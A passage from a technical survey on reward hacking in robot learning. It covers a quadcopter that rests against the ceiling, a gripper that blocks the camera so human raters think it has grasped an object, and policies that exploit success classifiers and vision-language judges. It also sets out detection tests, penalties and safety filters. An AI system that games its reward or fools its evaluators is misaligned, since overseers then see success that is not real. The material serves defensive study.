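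In a simpler example, a hobbyist wanted a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner to drive quickly without bumping into things, so the reward encouraged speed and penalised contact with the bumper sensors. According to the hobbyist's tweet, which *Specification Gaming Examples* cites, the robot learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers on its back. The fault was assuming that every collision would trigger a sensor. An accurate simulation of the Roomba would have led to the same behaviour, although it might have revealed the problem before the real robot hit anything.

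Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are one form of a more general problem, in which a designer makes assumptions about the world, often without noticing, and the policy earns reward where an assumption is false. Such assumptions include a wrong contact model and the belief that a laboratory contains no useful radio signals. A better simulator corrects only assumptions about physics. It would have prevented the swimmers' twitching and the Open Ant's jitter, but the quadcopter would still rest against the ceiling, because a real ceiling does hold it in place.

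## How unintended motions are detected

A quadcopter that rests against the ceiling earns the highest return its reward allows, so its learning curve looks perfect and does not show the fault.

Foerster described a similar case to Dharna and colleagues. His group was training teams of units to fight in the computer game StarCraft II, and the rewards rose as they would if the teams were learning to win. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found the units had left the area where the training program controlled them. The game's own AI, which was fairly competent, then took over the fighting.

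A robot can learn unintended behaviour even if its reward was checked against the real goal beforehand. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on flawed rewards in four simulated tasks, including road traffic and insulin dosing, and also scored them on the true goal. The two scores correlated strongly in most cases, yet training still produced policies that scored well on the flawed reward and badly on the true goal. The correlation was also weaker for trained policies than for the same networks early in training, so an early check would have overstated the agreement.

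### Measures that are not in the reward

When Wang and colleagues trained an aircraft to swing in place, controllers with similar returns flew it very differently. The researchers therefore computed three other measures for each saved controller: the aircraft's average distance from the target, the farthest the stick's upper end reached to either side, and the largest force at any time in the flight. They left these out of the reward because each describes a whole flight, whereas training needs feedback at every step.

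They then discarded every controller for which another was at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. Suppose controller A averages 0.5 metres from its target, reaches 0.3 metres to the side and peaks at 50 newtons. It rules out a controller with 0.6 metres, 0.4 metres and 55 newtons, but not one with 0.9 metres, 0.2 metres and 60 newtons, which needs less sideways room. The designer picks from the remaining controllers, for instance the most compact one for flight through a gap.

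The result depends on how the designer defines the measures. Controllers that spun needed more force at first than those that swung, but only half as much once their motion was steady. Because the group counted the whole flight, spinning did worse on force as well as on space. If they had counted only the steady part, a spinning controller would probably have passed the screening as the one that used the least force.

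To find out when an aircraft had settled into a cycle, the group fitted a curve to its distance from the target, leaving out the first five seconds:

d(t) = A₀ + A₁ cos ωt + A₂ sin ωt

The aircraft counts as settled once its measured distance from the target stays within a threshold of the fitted curve, for example 0.1 metres. For one swinging controller, the fit gave A₀ = 0.76 metres, A₁ = 0.11 metres, A₂ close to zero and ω = 14.46 radians per second, and the aircraft settled after about 2.8 seconds. It then stayed about three-quarters of a metre from its target (A₀) and swung with a period of 2π/ω, or 0.43 seconds.

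The threshold is loose in this case. An aircraft that stayed motionless 0.76 metres from the target would never differ from the curve by more than 0.11 metres, so it would almost meet the threshold for swinging. Even a close fit shows only that a motion repeats, which is also true of the spin.

### Requirements with times in them

An average over a whole flight can hide a brief failure. Bernini and colleagues avoided this by writing their requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating when a measured quantity must stay within certain limits. Their policy controls how fast a simulated Crazyflie rotates about each axis and has to match a commanded rate that changes in steps.

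The requirements apply whenever the command changes to a new value and stays there for half a second. In the first quarter of a second, the drone may not overshoot the new value by more than 10% of the change. In the second quarter, it may not differ from the new value by more than 5% of the change. For example, if the command goes from 0 to 0.4 radians per second, the drone may not exceed 0.44 at first and must then stay between 0.38 and 0.42. The group also recorded how long the drone took to come within 5% of the command.

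The logic also gives a margin, which measures how far the drone is from violating a requirement at its worst moment. A drone that peaks at 0.43 has a margin of 0.01 on the first requirement. One that reaches 0.46 for a single instant has a margin of −0.02, however well it flies the rest of the time. The training reward was much less sensitive to brief spikes because it added up the error over one-second episodes. With a control update every 0.03 seconds, a spike lasting one update affected only 3% of the episode.

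Bernini and colleagues tested each of about 5,000 controllers on a hundred 20-second flights, and only 9 controllers met the specification. One of the best had excellent scores but still showed short spikes in its rotation. The group attributed the spikes to the network reacting on one axis to errors on another. A network that controlled only the roll axis had no spikes.

A controller can also fail strict limits just because it is slow. A conventional controller that never overshot met the second requirement only 0.5% of the time, largely because it took about 0.4 seconds to reach the commanded rate. More importantly, a program can only check requirements that someone has thought of. For example, the quadcopter at the ceiling would pass a requirement to stay off the floor for 20 seconds.

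### Faults in the test itself

Bora found three ways a test can mislead even if it measures the right thing. All three come from the simulated humanoid with the twisted waist, so the numbers are from one robot and one training run, but the reasoning applies to other robots.

The first fault is that averaging can hide a large error in one joint. Bora was teaching the robot to lift one leg, and the program raised the target height whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. It did so seven times, as fast as its rules allowed, while the robot kept both feet on the ground. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the logged average was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians.

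If one of J joints misses by e during a fraction ρ of the motion, and no other error is larger than ε, the average is at most

ρe/J + ε

With ten joints and ρ = 0.3, the failed hip adds only 0.03 radians to the average. If ε is 0.04, the hip could miss by 7 radians, more than a full turn, before the average reached the threshold. Counting falls would not help either, because a robot with both feet on the ground doesn't fall. Bora corrects this by using the peak error of the joints that are supposed to move and checking the outcome directly. The lifted foot must carry less than 1 newton for a minimum part of the swing and reach a minimum height. Bora also recommends counting how often such a check blocks an advance, since a check that never does so gives no information.

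The second fault comes from the random changes that the program adds to motor commands during training. Measured foot height was 61 to 69% of its target, but without the random changes the policy did not lift the foot at all. At the ankle, the changes were about 40 degrees, enough to tip the foot onto its toe while it still carried about half the robot's weight. More training data would only have made the measurement of this effect more precise. The correction is to switch off the random changes for testing and count height only while the force on the foot is below 1 newton.

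The third fault made a gentle push look more dangerous than a hard one. Bora's test reset all the robots together, waited a fixed time and then pushed them. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88% of them, but a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. Because the robots had started together, they were all at the same point in their stride when the push came, so the test measured that one point rather than the whole stride. Adding robots would not have removed the error. Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, and the fall rates rose with the strength of the push, as one would expect:

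| Push | Falls while walking | Falls while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

Ideally, the window lasts a whole number of strides. With a stride of 0.8 seconds and a window of 1 second, a quarter of the stride gets twice the weight of the rest.

Summaries can also mislead. One of Bora's scripts looked for the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction. The result looked good, but 38% of the robots fell when the push came from another direction. A claim that a robot survives pushes from every direction has to be based on the direction that causes the most falls.

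### People and classifiers as judges

Many faults, such as a six-legged robot walking on its back, are obvious to anyone watching. But video doesn't show forces or motor temperatures, and viewers can easily miss a 0.03-second spike because it lasts only about one frame.

The best-known failure of this kind comes from a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, retold by Dharna and colleagues. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated gripper and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object, and a program learned a reward from their choices. The gripper learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. A single camera shows little about distance along its line of sight, so a gripper well in front of an object can look much like one closed around it. The researchers solved this problem by adding visual cues for depth.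 A second camera at the side would also have shown the gap between the gripper and the object.

A success classifier is a network that estimates from an image whether the robot has done its task. It can judge far more attempts than a person can, but a policy can exploit it, as the arm with the peculiar movement did. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a physical arm three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. Policies trained with an ordinary classifier failed all ten trials of each task.

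Their remedy also detects false successes. At regular intervals, the program picks the recent image with the highest estimated chance of success and asks a person whether it shows a success. Only images that the classifier rates highly can be false successes, so 25 to 75 questions were enough for a whole training run, one for every 250 to 500 time steps. The group combined these questions with an existing method that adds the images the policy produces to the classifier's examples of failure, and the arm then succeeded in all ten trials of each task. With the questions alone, it succeeded in six trials with the mug, ten with the cloth and none with the book.

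Ten trials are few, since a policy that works 90% of the time would still succeed in all ten about a third of the time. The method of adding visited states to the failure examples is nevertheless still in use, and *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, includes it as an alternative to hand-picked examples.

### Vision-language models as judges

Many designers now use vision-language models, networks trained on images and text. These models can judge any task from a video and a written instruction, but they make similar mistakes. In *RoboReward* (2026), for example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robots, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as instructed. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot was trained to assemble a nut with only a model's judgement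 as its reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini fail mainly by giving high success ratings when true success is low. The paper's specialised judge more often gave rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from, a failure that is at least visible in the reward curve. All the judges repeatedly missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave partial credit to a robot that was only close to its goal or lined up with it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) documents judges that reward the same motion differently when the instruction is paraphrased, so rewording the instruction is a simple way to test a judge.

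Another easy measure is to require the judge to be more confident before an attempt counts as successful. *VLAW* (2026) requires the judge to give the answer "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the number of false successes. This can work only if the judge is less confident about false successes than about real ones, which is not always the case.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from a reward model called Robometer. Robometer's training recipe ends an episode once the estimated chance of success exceeds 0.6. The estimate passed this threshold in 89% of the attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer, but in only 73% of the successful ones. For comparison, the group also trained policies on the simulator's exact record of task progress.

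| Policy | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Trained on the exact record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

A designer who looked only at the success rate would have been satisfied with Robometer, which also passed the usual check of a judge. Given a random success and a random failure, it scores the success higher with a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, the probability is only 0.54. Such cases made up only about a sixth of all failures. For the others, most of which made little progress, the probability works out at about 0.91. The overall figure therefore masked Robometer's weakness on wrong-drawer failures, the one kind that became more common during training.

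### Automatic detection

Pan and colleagues proposed a test for programs that detect faulty policies without access to the true goal. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must label other policies as acceptable or problematic. The group produced 74 policies by varying the size of the network, since larger networks often exploited a flawed reward more. One member of the group labelled 38 of them problematic based on their true reward. The tasks were simulations of road traffic and an epidemic, and did not involve robots.

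The detectors run the unknown policy and pause it at regular intervals. At each pause, they measure the difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action in the current situation. One detector averages these differences over the run, and another takes the gap between the largest and the smallest. The table shows how often each detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one.

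| Task | Policies | Problematic | Mean difference (Jensen-Shannon) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, misweighted reward | 10 | 7 | 81% | 76% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 75% | 57% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 23 | 7 | 53% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted reward | 12 | 9 | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 45% | 88% |

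Every detector in the comparison scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would give 50%. The samples are also small. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so the 81% score there means 17 correct comparisons out of 21. Pan and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught. On that task, every detector's best F1 score is 0.824, the same as a program would get by flagging all ten policies.

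A similar comparison would detect the quadcopter at the ceiling, because its full thrust differs at every step from that of a trusted hovering policy. But it would also flag a new gait that is better than the trusted one. The trusted policy may also never have encountered the situations in which the program queries it, such as being pressed against a ceiling.

Luo and colleagues offer a more specific check, which predicts before training whether a known kind of failure will become more common. In the kind of training they analyse, a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. If every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score, the best policy under this penalty changes the outcomes' shares according to

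new share ∝ old share × exp(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. As an illustration, suppose that a success scores 0.60, opening the wrong drawer 0.58 and any other failure 0.20, with β = 0.5. Shares of 17%, 14% and 69% then become 28%, 22% and 50%. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow at the expense of attempts in which little happened, even though the judge correctly ranks successes first.

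Researchers can check for unintended motions before training by running the policy, sorting its attempts by outcome and comparing the average scores. An unwanted outcome will become more common during training if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. This prediction held in all nine studies in which the researchers tried it. In a stacking task with three arrangements of the objects, they correctly predicted which arrangement would lead to more wrong stacks. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

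The check misses any motion that never occurs before training. This matters less for an arm that has already learned from demonstrations than for a quadcopter that starts with random commands. Sorting the attempts also requires the designer to recognise the unwanted outcome.

### Disturbances, other starts and a second simulator

An unintended stable motion will usually pass a stability test, because the test measures whether a motion persists. Bora's policy with the twisted waist fell less often than the corrected policy. Testers should therefore record where the robot ends up after a disturbance as well as whether it falls.

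Test results can depend heavily on the type of disturbance. Bernini and colleagues flew their best controller in gusts of up to 10 metres per second, and it still met the second requirement 97% of the time. When they limited one motor to as little as 80% of its maximum power, the figure fell to 82%, and the largest error in a flight averaged almost one and a half times the commanded step. They had also tested on flights twenty times as long as the training episodes, which gives slow faults more time to appear.

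Varying the starting state can reveal motions that a single start would miss, just as a rimless wheel that always starts fast never shows that it can also come to rest. If the basin of attraction of a bad mode covers a fraction p of the starting states, n random starts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of a robot's possible starting states lead to an unintended motion, a test with ten random starts will miss that motion about 60% of the time, and a test with sixty will miss it about 5% of the time. The starts also have to cover the conditions in which the robot will work, which are often more varied than those in training.

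A second simulator can help detect simulator exploits, because it is unlikely to contain exactly the same error. Wang and colleagues tested their method again in Simscape, a separate tool for simulating physical systems. An easier option is to halve the original simulator's time step while keeping the policy's update rate the same. In the stiff-floor example, this quarters the maximum energy that a late contact can add. If a gait then becomes much slower, it probably depended on the error. But a second simulator won't expose a motion that real physics allows, such as resting against the ceiling, or an omission that both simulators share, such as motor heating.

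### A test set for the quadcopter at the ceiling

The drone from the earlier example can produce thrust equal to twice its weight and flies under a ceiling at 3 metres. The designer wants it to hover in open air. The tests should distinguish a policy that hovers from one that rests against the ceiling at full thrust and from one that repeatedly hits the ceiling, drops and climbs again.

The most useful measurement is the average vertical thrust. Over time, the vertical forces on a drone that stays within a fixed range of heights average to zero. If only its rotors and gravity act on it, its average vertical thrust must equal its weight, and any excess means that something above is pushing it down. The bouncing drone's rotors produce a thrust of twice its weight for 1.09 seconds of each 1.54-second cycle, so its average thrust is 1.4 times its weight.

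| Test | Hovering at 1 m | Resting on the ceiling | Bouncing off the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return over 15 seconds | full | full | full |
| Falls after a downward push of 1 m/s | none | none | none |
| Average vertical thrust ÷ weight | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Periodic curve fitted to height | flat | flat | period of 1.54 s |
| Ceiling raised by half a metre | stays at 1 m | rises half a metre | top of bounce rises half a metre |

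The first two tests don't distinguish between the policies. After the push, the resting drone sinks by 5 centimetres and returns to the ceiling in 0.2 seconds, which would seem an excellent recovery if only falls were counted. The fitted curve reveals only the bounce, while the thrust measurement and the raised ceiling reveal both faults.

Raising the ceiling works because ceiling height should not affect a drone that hovers well below it. Luo and colleagues applied the same principle to their judge. They rescored each attempt using images in which the objects not named in the instruction were back in their original places. Training on these scores no longer increased the wrong-drawer failures.

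Starting the drone with a slight rotation tests whether the policy can balance, because it has to level the drone before it can hover. A policy that runs all four rotors at full power does nothing to correct the rotation, so a drone that starts out rotating at 1 radian per second will have turned by nearly 40 degrees when it reaches the ceiling.

A tester cannot reliably estimate a real drone's thrust from its power use, because rotors need less power for the same thrust near a ceiling. A tester who relied on power could conclude that the drone was producing less thrust than its weight. An upward-facing distance sensor would show that the drone was touching the ceiling.

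## Preventing unintended motions and limiting the damage on real robots

When a simulated drone hits the ceiling, the simulation only has to be reset. The quadcopter in the worked example hits the ceiling at 6.3 metres per second. A real drone at that speed, with the mass of the perching drone that Zou and colleagues built, would carry about 22 joules, as much as if it had been dropped from 2 metres, and it could then fall on anyone underneath. A real humanoid with the 69-kilogram mass of Bora's simulated robot could injure someone just by falling over.

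Ordinary training damages robots more slowly. Besides the worn feet, Lupu and colleagues report cracked leg housings, a fractured hip cover and a leg that broke during a learning run, perhaps because a screw was missing. They designed the robot to tolerate random commands. Its knee motors have a nominal torque of 0.82 newton metres, although standing on two bent legs needs only about 0.66, and its joint limits stop the legs from hitting each other. They also shortened the fully random first phase of one algorithm from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), and the robot learned about as well. Such precautions reduce the damage from any learned motion but don't make a bad motion less likely.

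### Jerky commands on a real quadcopter

A group at Boston University found that policies which flew smoothly in simulation could be almost useless on a real racing drone. Its earlier training method, Neuroflight, produced dozens of networks that controlled the drone's rotation while a pilot set the throttle, but only one was controllable in the air. That network's motor commands still oscillated strongly at around 330 cycles per second. The drone drew 22.87 amps on average and its motors overheated, so the group had to limit its test flights.

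Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, blame jerky motor control on the reward, which added up five terms of very different sizes. A policy lost 20 points for changing a motor's output by a fifth of its range in one step, but gained 660 points in the same step if it was on target at about a third of full power. The reward therefore did little to encourage smooth control.

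The new reward uses three scores between 0 and 1. They measure how well the drone follows the commanded rotation, how close each motor is to its usual hovering power, and how little the commands change from step to step. The reward is their geometric mean:

reward = (tracking × thrust × smoothness)^(1/3)

A policy with two perfect scores and a third score of 0.1 would get 0.70 from an ordinary average but only 0.46 from this formula, so excellent tracking can't make up for very jerky commands.

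The group also gave the network its last command as an input, made the simulated pilot's commands more varied, and stopped training after about a million steps. The table compares the new policy's results in real flight with those of the one usable earlier policy and a conventional controller.

| | Conventional controller | Earlier policy | New policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in rotation | 5.01°/s | 5.19°/s | 4.20°/s |
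| Average current | 8.07 A | 22.87 A | 5.86 A |
| Main frequency of the oscillation | not given | 330 Hz | 130 Hz |
| Training time | none | nearly 9 hours | under 50 minutes |

Every policy from the new method could fly the drone, but the group changed several things at once, so the geometric mean may not be the only reason. Some policies still jolted the drone in roll or pitch when the pilot asked for a large change in yaw. Longer training improved the simulated results but seemed to make the real motor commands noisier, which suggests that the policies were beginning to fit the simulator's errors.

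This reward would also discourage a quadcopter from resting against the ceiling. A drone pressed there at constant full power would get perfect scores for smoothness and for tracking, since the ceiling keeps it level. If the drone needs only half power to hover, its thrust score at the ceiling would be 0.5 and its reward 0.79 per step, compared with 1 for hovering. Hovering is therefore the better policy, but a drone still learning to balance might well score less than 0.79.

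### Repairing the reward

The humanoid that crept forward when told to stand still had a reward with a flat peak. Bora repaired it with a cost of λ points for each metre per second of speed, charged only when the command is to stand still. If drifting brings a benefit of a points for each metre per second, the slope of the total reward at zero speed is now

a − λ

which is negative whenever λ is larger than a. Standing still is then better than any slow drift. With λ = 1.5, the measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. A robot that drifts at the upper figure still moves 2.4 metres in a minute, so it would need some way of correcting its position before it could stand near a staircase.

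Bora's other repair is to give every joint that the policy controls a term in the reward. For the waist that had settled on its mechanical limit, Bora gave the robot an angle to follow, chosen at random within about 40 degrees either way and set to zero half the time. The reward for following it is

exp(−(q − q*)²/0.2²)

where q is the waist angle and q* the commanded one, both in radians. If the command is zero, a waist at its 45-degree limit earns practically nothing from this term. When told to turn 34 degrees, one trained policy held the waist at 28 to 36 degrees. One weakness is that the formula is almost flat far from the target, so it would do little to free a joint that was already stuck at its limit.

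These repairs work only for faults that the designer has thought of. Language models can now write reward code, as Bora mentions in passing, but whether this leads to fewer unintended motions is still an open question. A language model might well include the waist term that an engineer forgot. However, if a program tries many candidate rewards and keeps the one whose policy gets the highest success rate, training can exploit the measure of success. The judges that accepted the wrong drawer suggest that this danger is real.

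### Randomising the simulator

Another remedy is domain randomisation, which means training the policy in many slightly different simulators. Each episode uses new values for quantities such as friction, mass, motor delay and floor stiffness.

It works against simulator exploits because the return is an average over all the variants. Suppose that a jittering gait earns 30 points in simulators with one kind of floor and 5 points in the rest, while ordinary walking earns 20 in all of them. If the jitter works in a share p of the simulators, it earns on average

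30p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 25p

points, which is more than walking earns only if p is above 60%. In a single simulator where it works, p is 100% and the jitter wins.

Intensive randomisation seems well suited to preventing the Open Ant's jitter, since the jitter depended on the simulator's contact settings. Lupu and colleagues suggest it as a workaround for such exploits, but they didn't test it.

Bora's humanoid offers some evidence on randomising the conditions of a task rather than its physics, though only from one simulated robot and one training run. When trained with its arms fixed, the robot fell over if one arm was held out sideways. Bora then moved the arms during training, through random poses and set sequences at random speeds. After a later stage added faster sequences, the robot's largest tilt during the fastest one dropped by more than a third, and its drift dropped from 37 to 14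 centimetres.

Randomisation protects a robot mainly within the range the designer chose. Bora's training included pushes of up to 0.5 metres per second, and the robot fell far more often after stronger ones. Randomisation also doesn't help with errors that all the variants share, such as leaving out motor heat. A quadcopter can rest against the ceiling whatever the friction or motor delay, so randomising those would not change the return it gets for resting there.

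Averaging over the variants may also fail to prevent jitter if the policy can distinguish between them. The policy could take a few steps, detect whether the floor is exploitable, and jitter only if it is. This would be harmless on a real robot as long as the policy never misclassified the real floor as exploitable.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers often have a policy that does the task safely but not very well, such as a conventional hover controller or a network trained on human demonstrations. They can train a better policy while penalising it for departing from the safe one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows how large the penalty has to be.

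They assume that the reward and the true goal are correlated over the situations the trusted policy visits, with a correlation of r. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when a policy trained on the reward does worse on the true goal than the trusted policy. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [reward gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations under that policy. χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they visit. Each situation has a ratio, which is how often the new policy visits it divided by how often the trusted policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

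Suppose a trusted policy spends 1% of its time against the ceiling, and a new policy spends all its time there, in the same mix of situations. The ratio is 100 everywhere the new policy goes, so χ² is 99. With r = 0.8, the square root is about 6, so the reward would have to rise by six standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any true gain. If the trusted policy never touches the ceiling, the ratio is infinite and no rise in reward is enough to guarantee a gain.

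Many methods, including the usual training of chatbots, instead penalise a policy for choosing different actions from the trusted one. This penalty is easier to calculate but can miss large changes. A drone with 1% more thrust than it needs to hover takes almost the same action at every step as a hovering drone, but it reaches a ceiling 2 metres above it in 6.4 seconds. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in an insulin simulator, where a policy that gave slightly too little insulin at each step ended with blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

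They tested both penalties on several tasks that Pan and colleagues had used. The table gives the score on the true goal, where higher (less negative) is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
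| Penalty on different situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on visited situations prevented the collapse in all three tasks. It recovered most of the possible improvement in the insulin task but little in the epidemic task. These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who cannot measure the true goal would have to choose the strength some other way. The theory suggests a value that depends on r, which the designer would have to estimate. None of the tests used a physical robot.

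In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) call the earlier method's worst-case guarantee weak. They train the policy against the worst true goal that has the assumed correlation with the reward, and report better worst-case results in five simulated environments. The two guarantees differ in size, but algebra shows that both become positive at the same point, when the reward gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). So neither method gives a positive guarantee for a policy that spends its time in states the trusted policy never visited. This helps prevent unintended motions, but it also rules out most new gaits.

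### Reference motions the robot can follow

A designer can also show the robot the desired motion and reward it for following that motion closely. This leaves less room for surprises than rewarding speed or survival, provided the robot can physically perform the motion.

Bora's humanoid kept both feet on the ground during its leg-lifting lessons because it could not copy the motion it was given without falling over. The hand-written motion respected every joint limit, but in the lifted pose the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of its supporting foot. Because falling carried a large penalty, the best motion was the nearest safe one, which was to keep both feet down. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the random exploration, but none of them made the trained policy stand on one leg.

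The repair was geometric. Each degree of sideways lean at the supporting leg moved the centre of mass by about 0.95 centimetres, so a lean of 20 degrees brought it to within 2 centimetres of the foot. Bora then sent the repaired motion straight to the motors and let the policy add corrections:

joint target = rest position + policy's correction + reference motion

Without any correction, the robot kept its foot off the ground for the whole motion. A policy that had to discover the lean from the reward alone had leaned by only 1 to 3 degrees.

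Checking the centre of mass takes minutes and could save days of reward design. The check is valid only for slow motions, since a running robot's centre of mass is often not above its feet. For faster motions, playing the reference motion in the simulator without a policy shows whether at least part of it works. Bora adds that motions recorded from people are roughly feasible because a person has performed them, although a robot with different proportions may be unable to copy them.

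### Safety filters and the height limit

The remedies so far change what the policy learns, whereas a safety filter is a separate program between the policy and the motors. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes how the filter checks whether a command would break a limit now or make it impossible to avoid breaking one later. If so, the filter substitutes the closest safe command. One common type uses a model of the robot to simulate the next few moments and passes a command only if a safe path remains afterwards.

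A height limit shows why the filter has to look ahead. With its motors off, a drone rising at speed v continues upwards for a distance of

d = v²/(2g)

A quadcopter rising at 3 metres per second coasts another 0.46 metres after the filter cuts its motors, so under a 3-metre ceiling the filter must cut them at 2.54 metres. If the quadcopter climbs from 1 metre at full thrust, it reaches 4.4 metres per second at a height of 2 metres, and the filter must cut its motors there. It then coasts for almost a metre and stops just below the ceiling.

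A real filter needs more margin. At 3 metres per second, a delay of 0.05 seconds adds at least 15 centimetres to the stopping distance. A quadcopter balances by running its rotors at different speeds, so it can't level itself with the motors off. If the filter leaves enough thrust to support a fifth of the drone's weight, the stopping distance grows from 0.46 to 0.57 metres. The height limit should also be some way below the ceiling, because airflow near the ceiling pulls the drone up.

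The filter prevents the impact but does not change the incentive. Suppose the reward is still one point per step in the air. A policy that always commands full thrust now rises to the limit, where the filter cuts the thrust to match the drone's weight and holds the drone there. The drone earns the full return without having learned to control its height, and if someone switches the filter off, it flies into the ceiling.

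Further training would not correct this. Commands for 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times the drone's weight all become the same safe command and produce the same return, so training does not favour the gentler ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and describes the result as an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment.

Documented cases of a robot learning to rest on its safety filter's boundary for the reward are hard to find. Engineers report a related problem called chattering, in which the controller repeatedly commands the robot to cross a limit, the filter keeps stopping it, and the robot oscillates at the boundary. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, attribute chattering to filters that minimise only the correction at the next step. Their filter minimises corrections over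 a longer period, which reduced chattering on a Crazyflie drone by a factor of more than four. The motion is smoother, but the controller may still be commanding the robot to cross the limit.

### Training with the filter on

In their 2024 paper, the same group dealt with the controller as well. They kept the filter on during training, started episodes only in states from which the filter could keep the drone safe, and subtracted a penalty for each correction:

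penalty = α × (proposed command − safe command)²

If thrust is measured in units of the drone's weight and α is 0.5, a policy that commands full thrust at the height limit loses half a point per step, so its return with γ = 0.99 approaches 50 instead of 100. Commanding 1.5 times the weight loses only an eighth of a point per step. The penalty therefore gives training a gradient toward a thrust equal to the drone's weight.

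On a real Crazyflie, a policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, while one trained with the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and accurately. The group also reports that policies learned faster and broke no limits during training when it combined the filter with safe starting states.

The penalty stops the policy from pushing against the limit but doesn't make it move away from it. A drone that hovers exactly at the boundary needs no correction, so it receives no penalty. If the designer wants it to hover at 1 metre, the reward still has to include the height.

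Researchers disagree on whether the penalty is necessary. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward. The policy still adapts to the filter, because a blocked command no longer has the effect that would have earned reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise trains the policy with the filter it will use in operation, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a suitable filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits taken into account.

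These results assume that the filter stays on, in which case the penalty may be unnecessary. The penalty matters much more if the robot will later have to work without the filter. The corrections at the height limit don't reduce the survival reward, so without a penalty the policy has no incentive to avoid them.

One result on removing the filter is encouraging. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (2021) trained a simulated two-dimensional quadcopter with a safety guide and a penalty. The quadcopter never violated its limits in a million training steps, and it still flew for the full 250 steps after the researchers removed the guide. However, they judged the policy by how long it flew before hitting the ground or tilting too far, so the safe behaviour also scored best. A harder test would use a quadcopter that gets the same reward at the ceiling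 as anywhere else.

A filter also enforces only the limits that someone has written down. Laidlaw and colleagues make this objection to constraints in general, arguing that the difficulty moves from designing a reward to choosing constraints. A height limit is easy to write, but the overheated knee and the twisted waist would each have needed its own limit.

### From simulation to free flight

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using a filter early in training and lifting it gradually as the policy itself becomes safe. For the quadcopter, a cautious order might be:

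1. Train in randomised simulators with the filter on, then run the detection tests with it off. The average thrust and the raised ceiling both reveal a drone that is resting on something.
2. Hover the real drone briefly on a tether while recording motor current and temperature. The earlier Boston policy, which drew nearly three times the current of a conventional controller, would fail here.
3. Fly in a netted room with nobody inside and a height limit of 1.5 metres.
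4. Raise the limit by half a metre at a time. If the drone's resting height rises with it, the drone is leaning on the filter and should go back to the first stage.
5. Fly freely, with the filter still on as a backup and a record of every correction.

The third and fourth stages need many flights, for the same reason a test needs many random starting states. If the policy needs a correction in one flight in a hundred, it takes about 300 flights to be 95% sure of seeing one.

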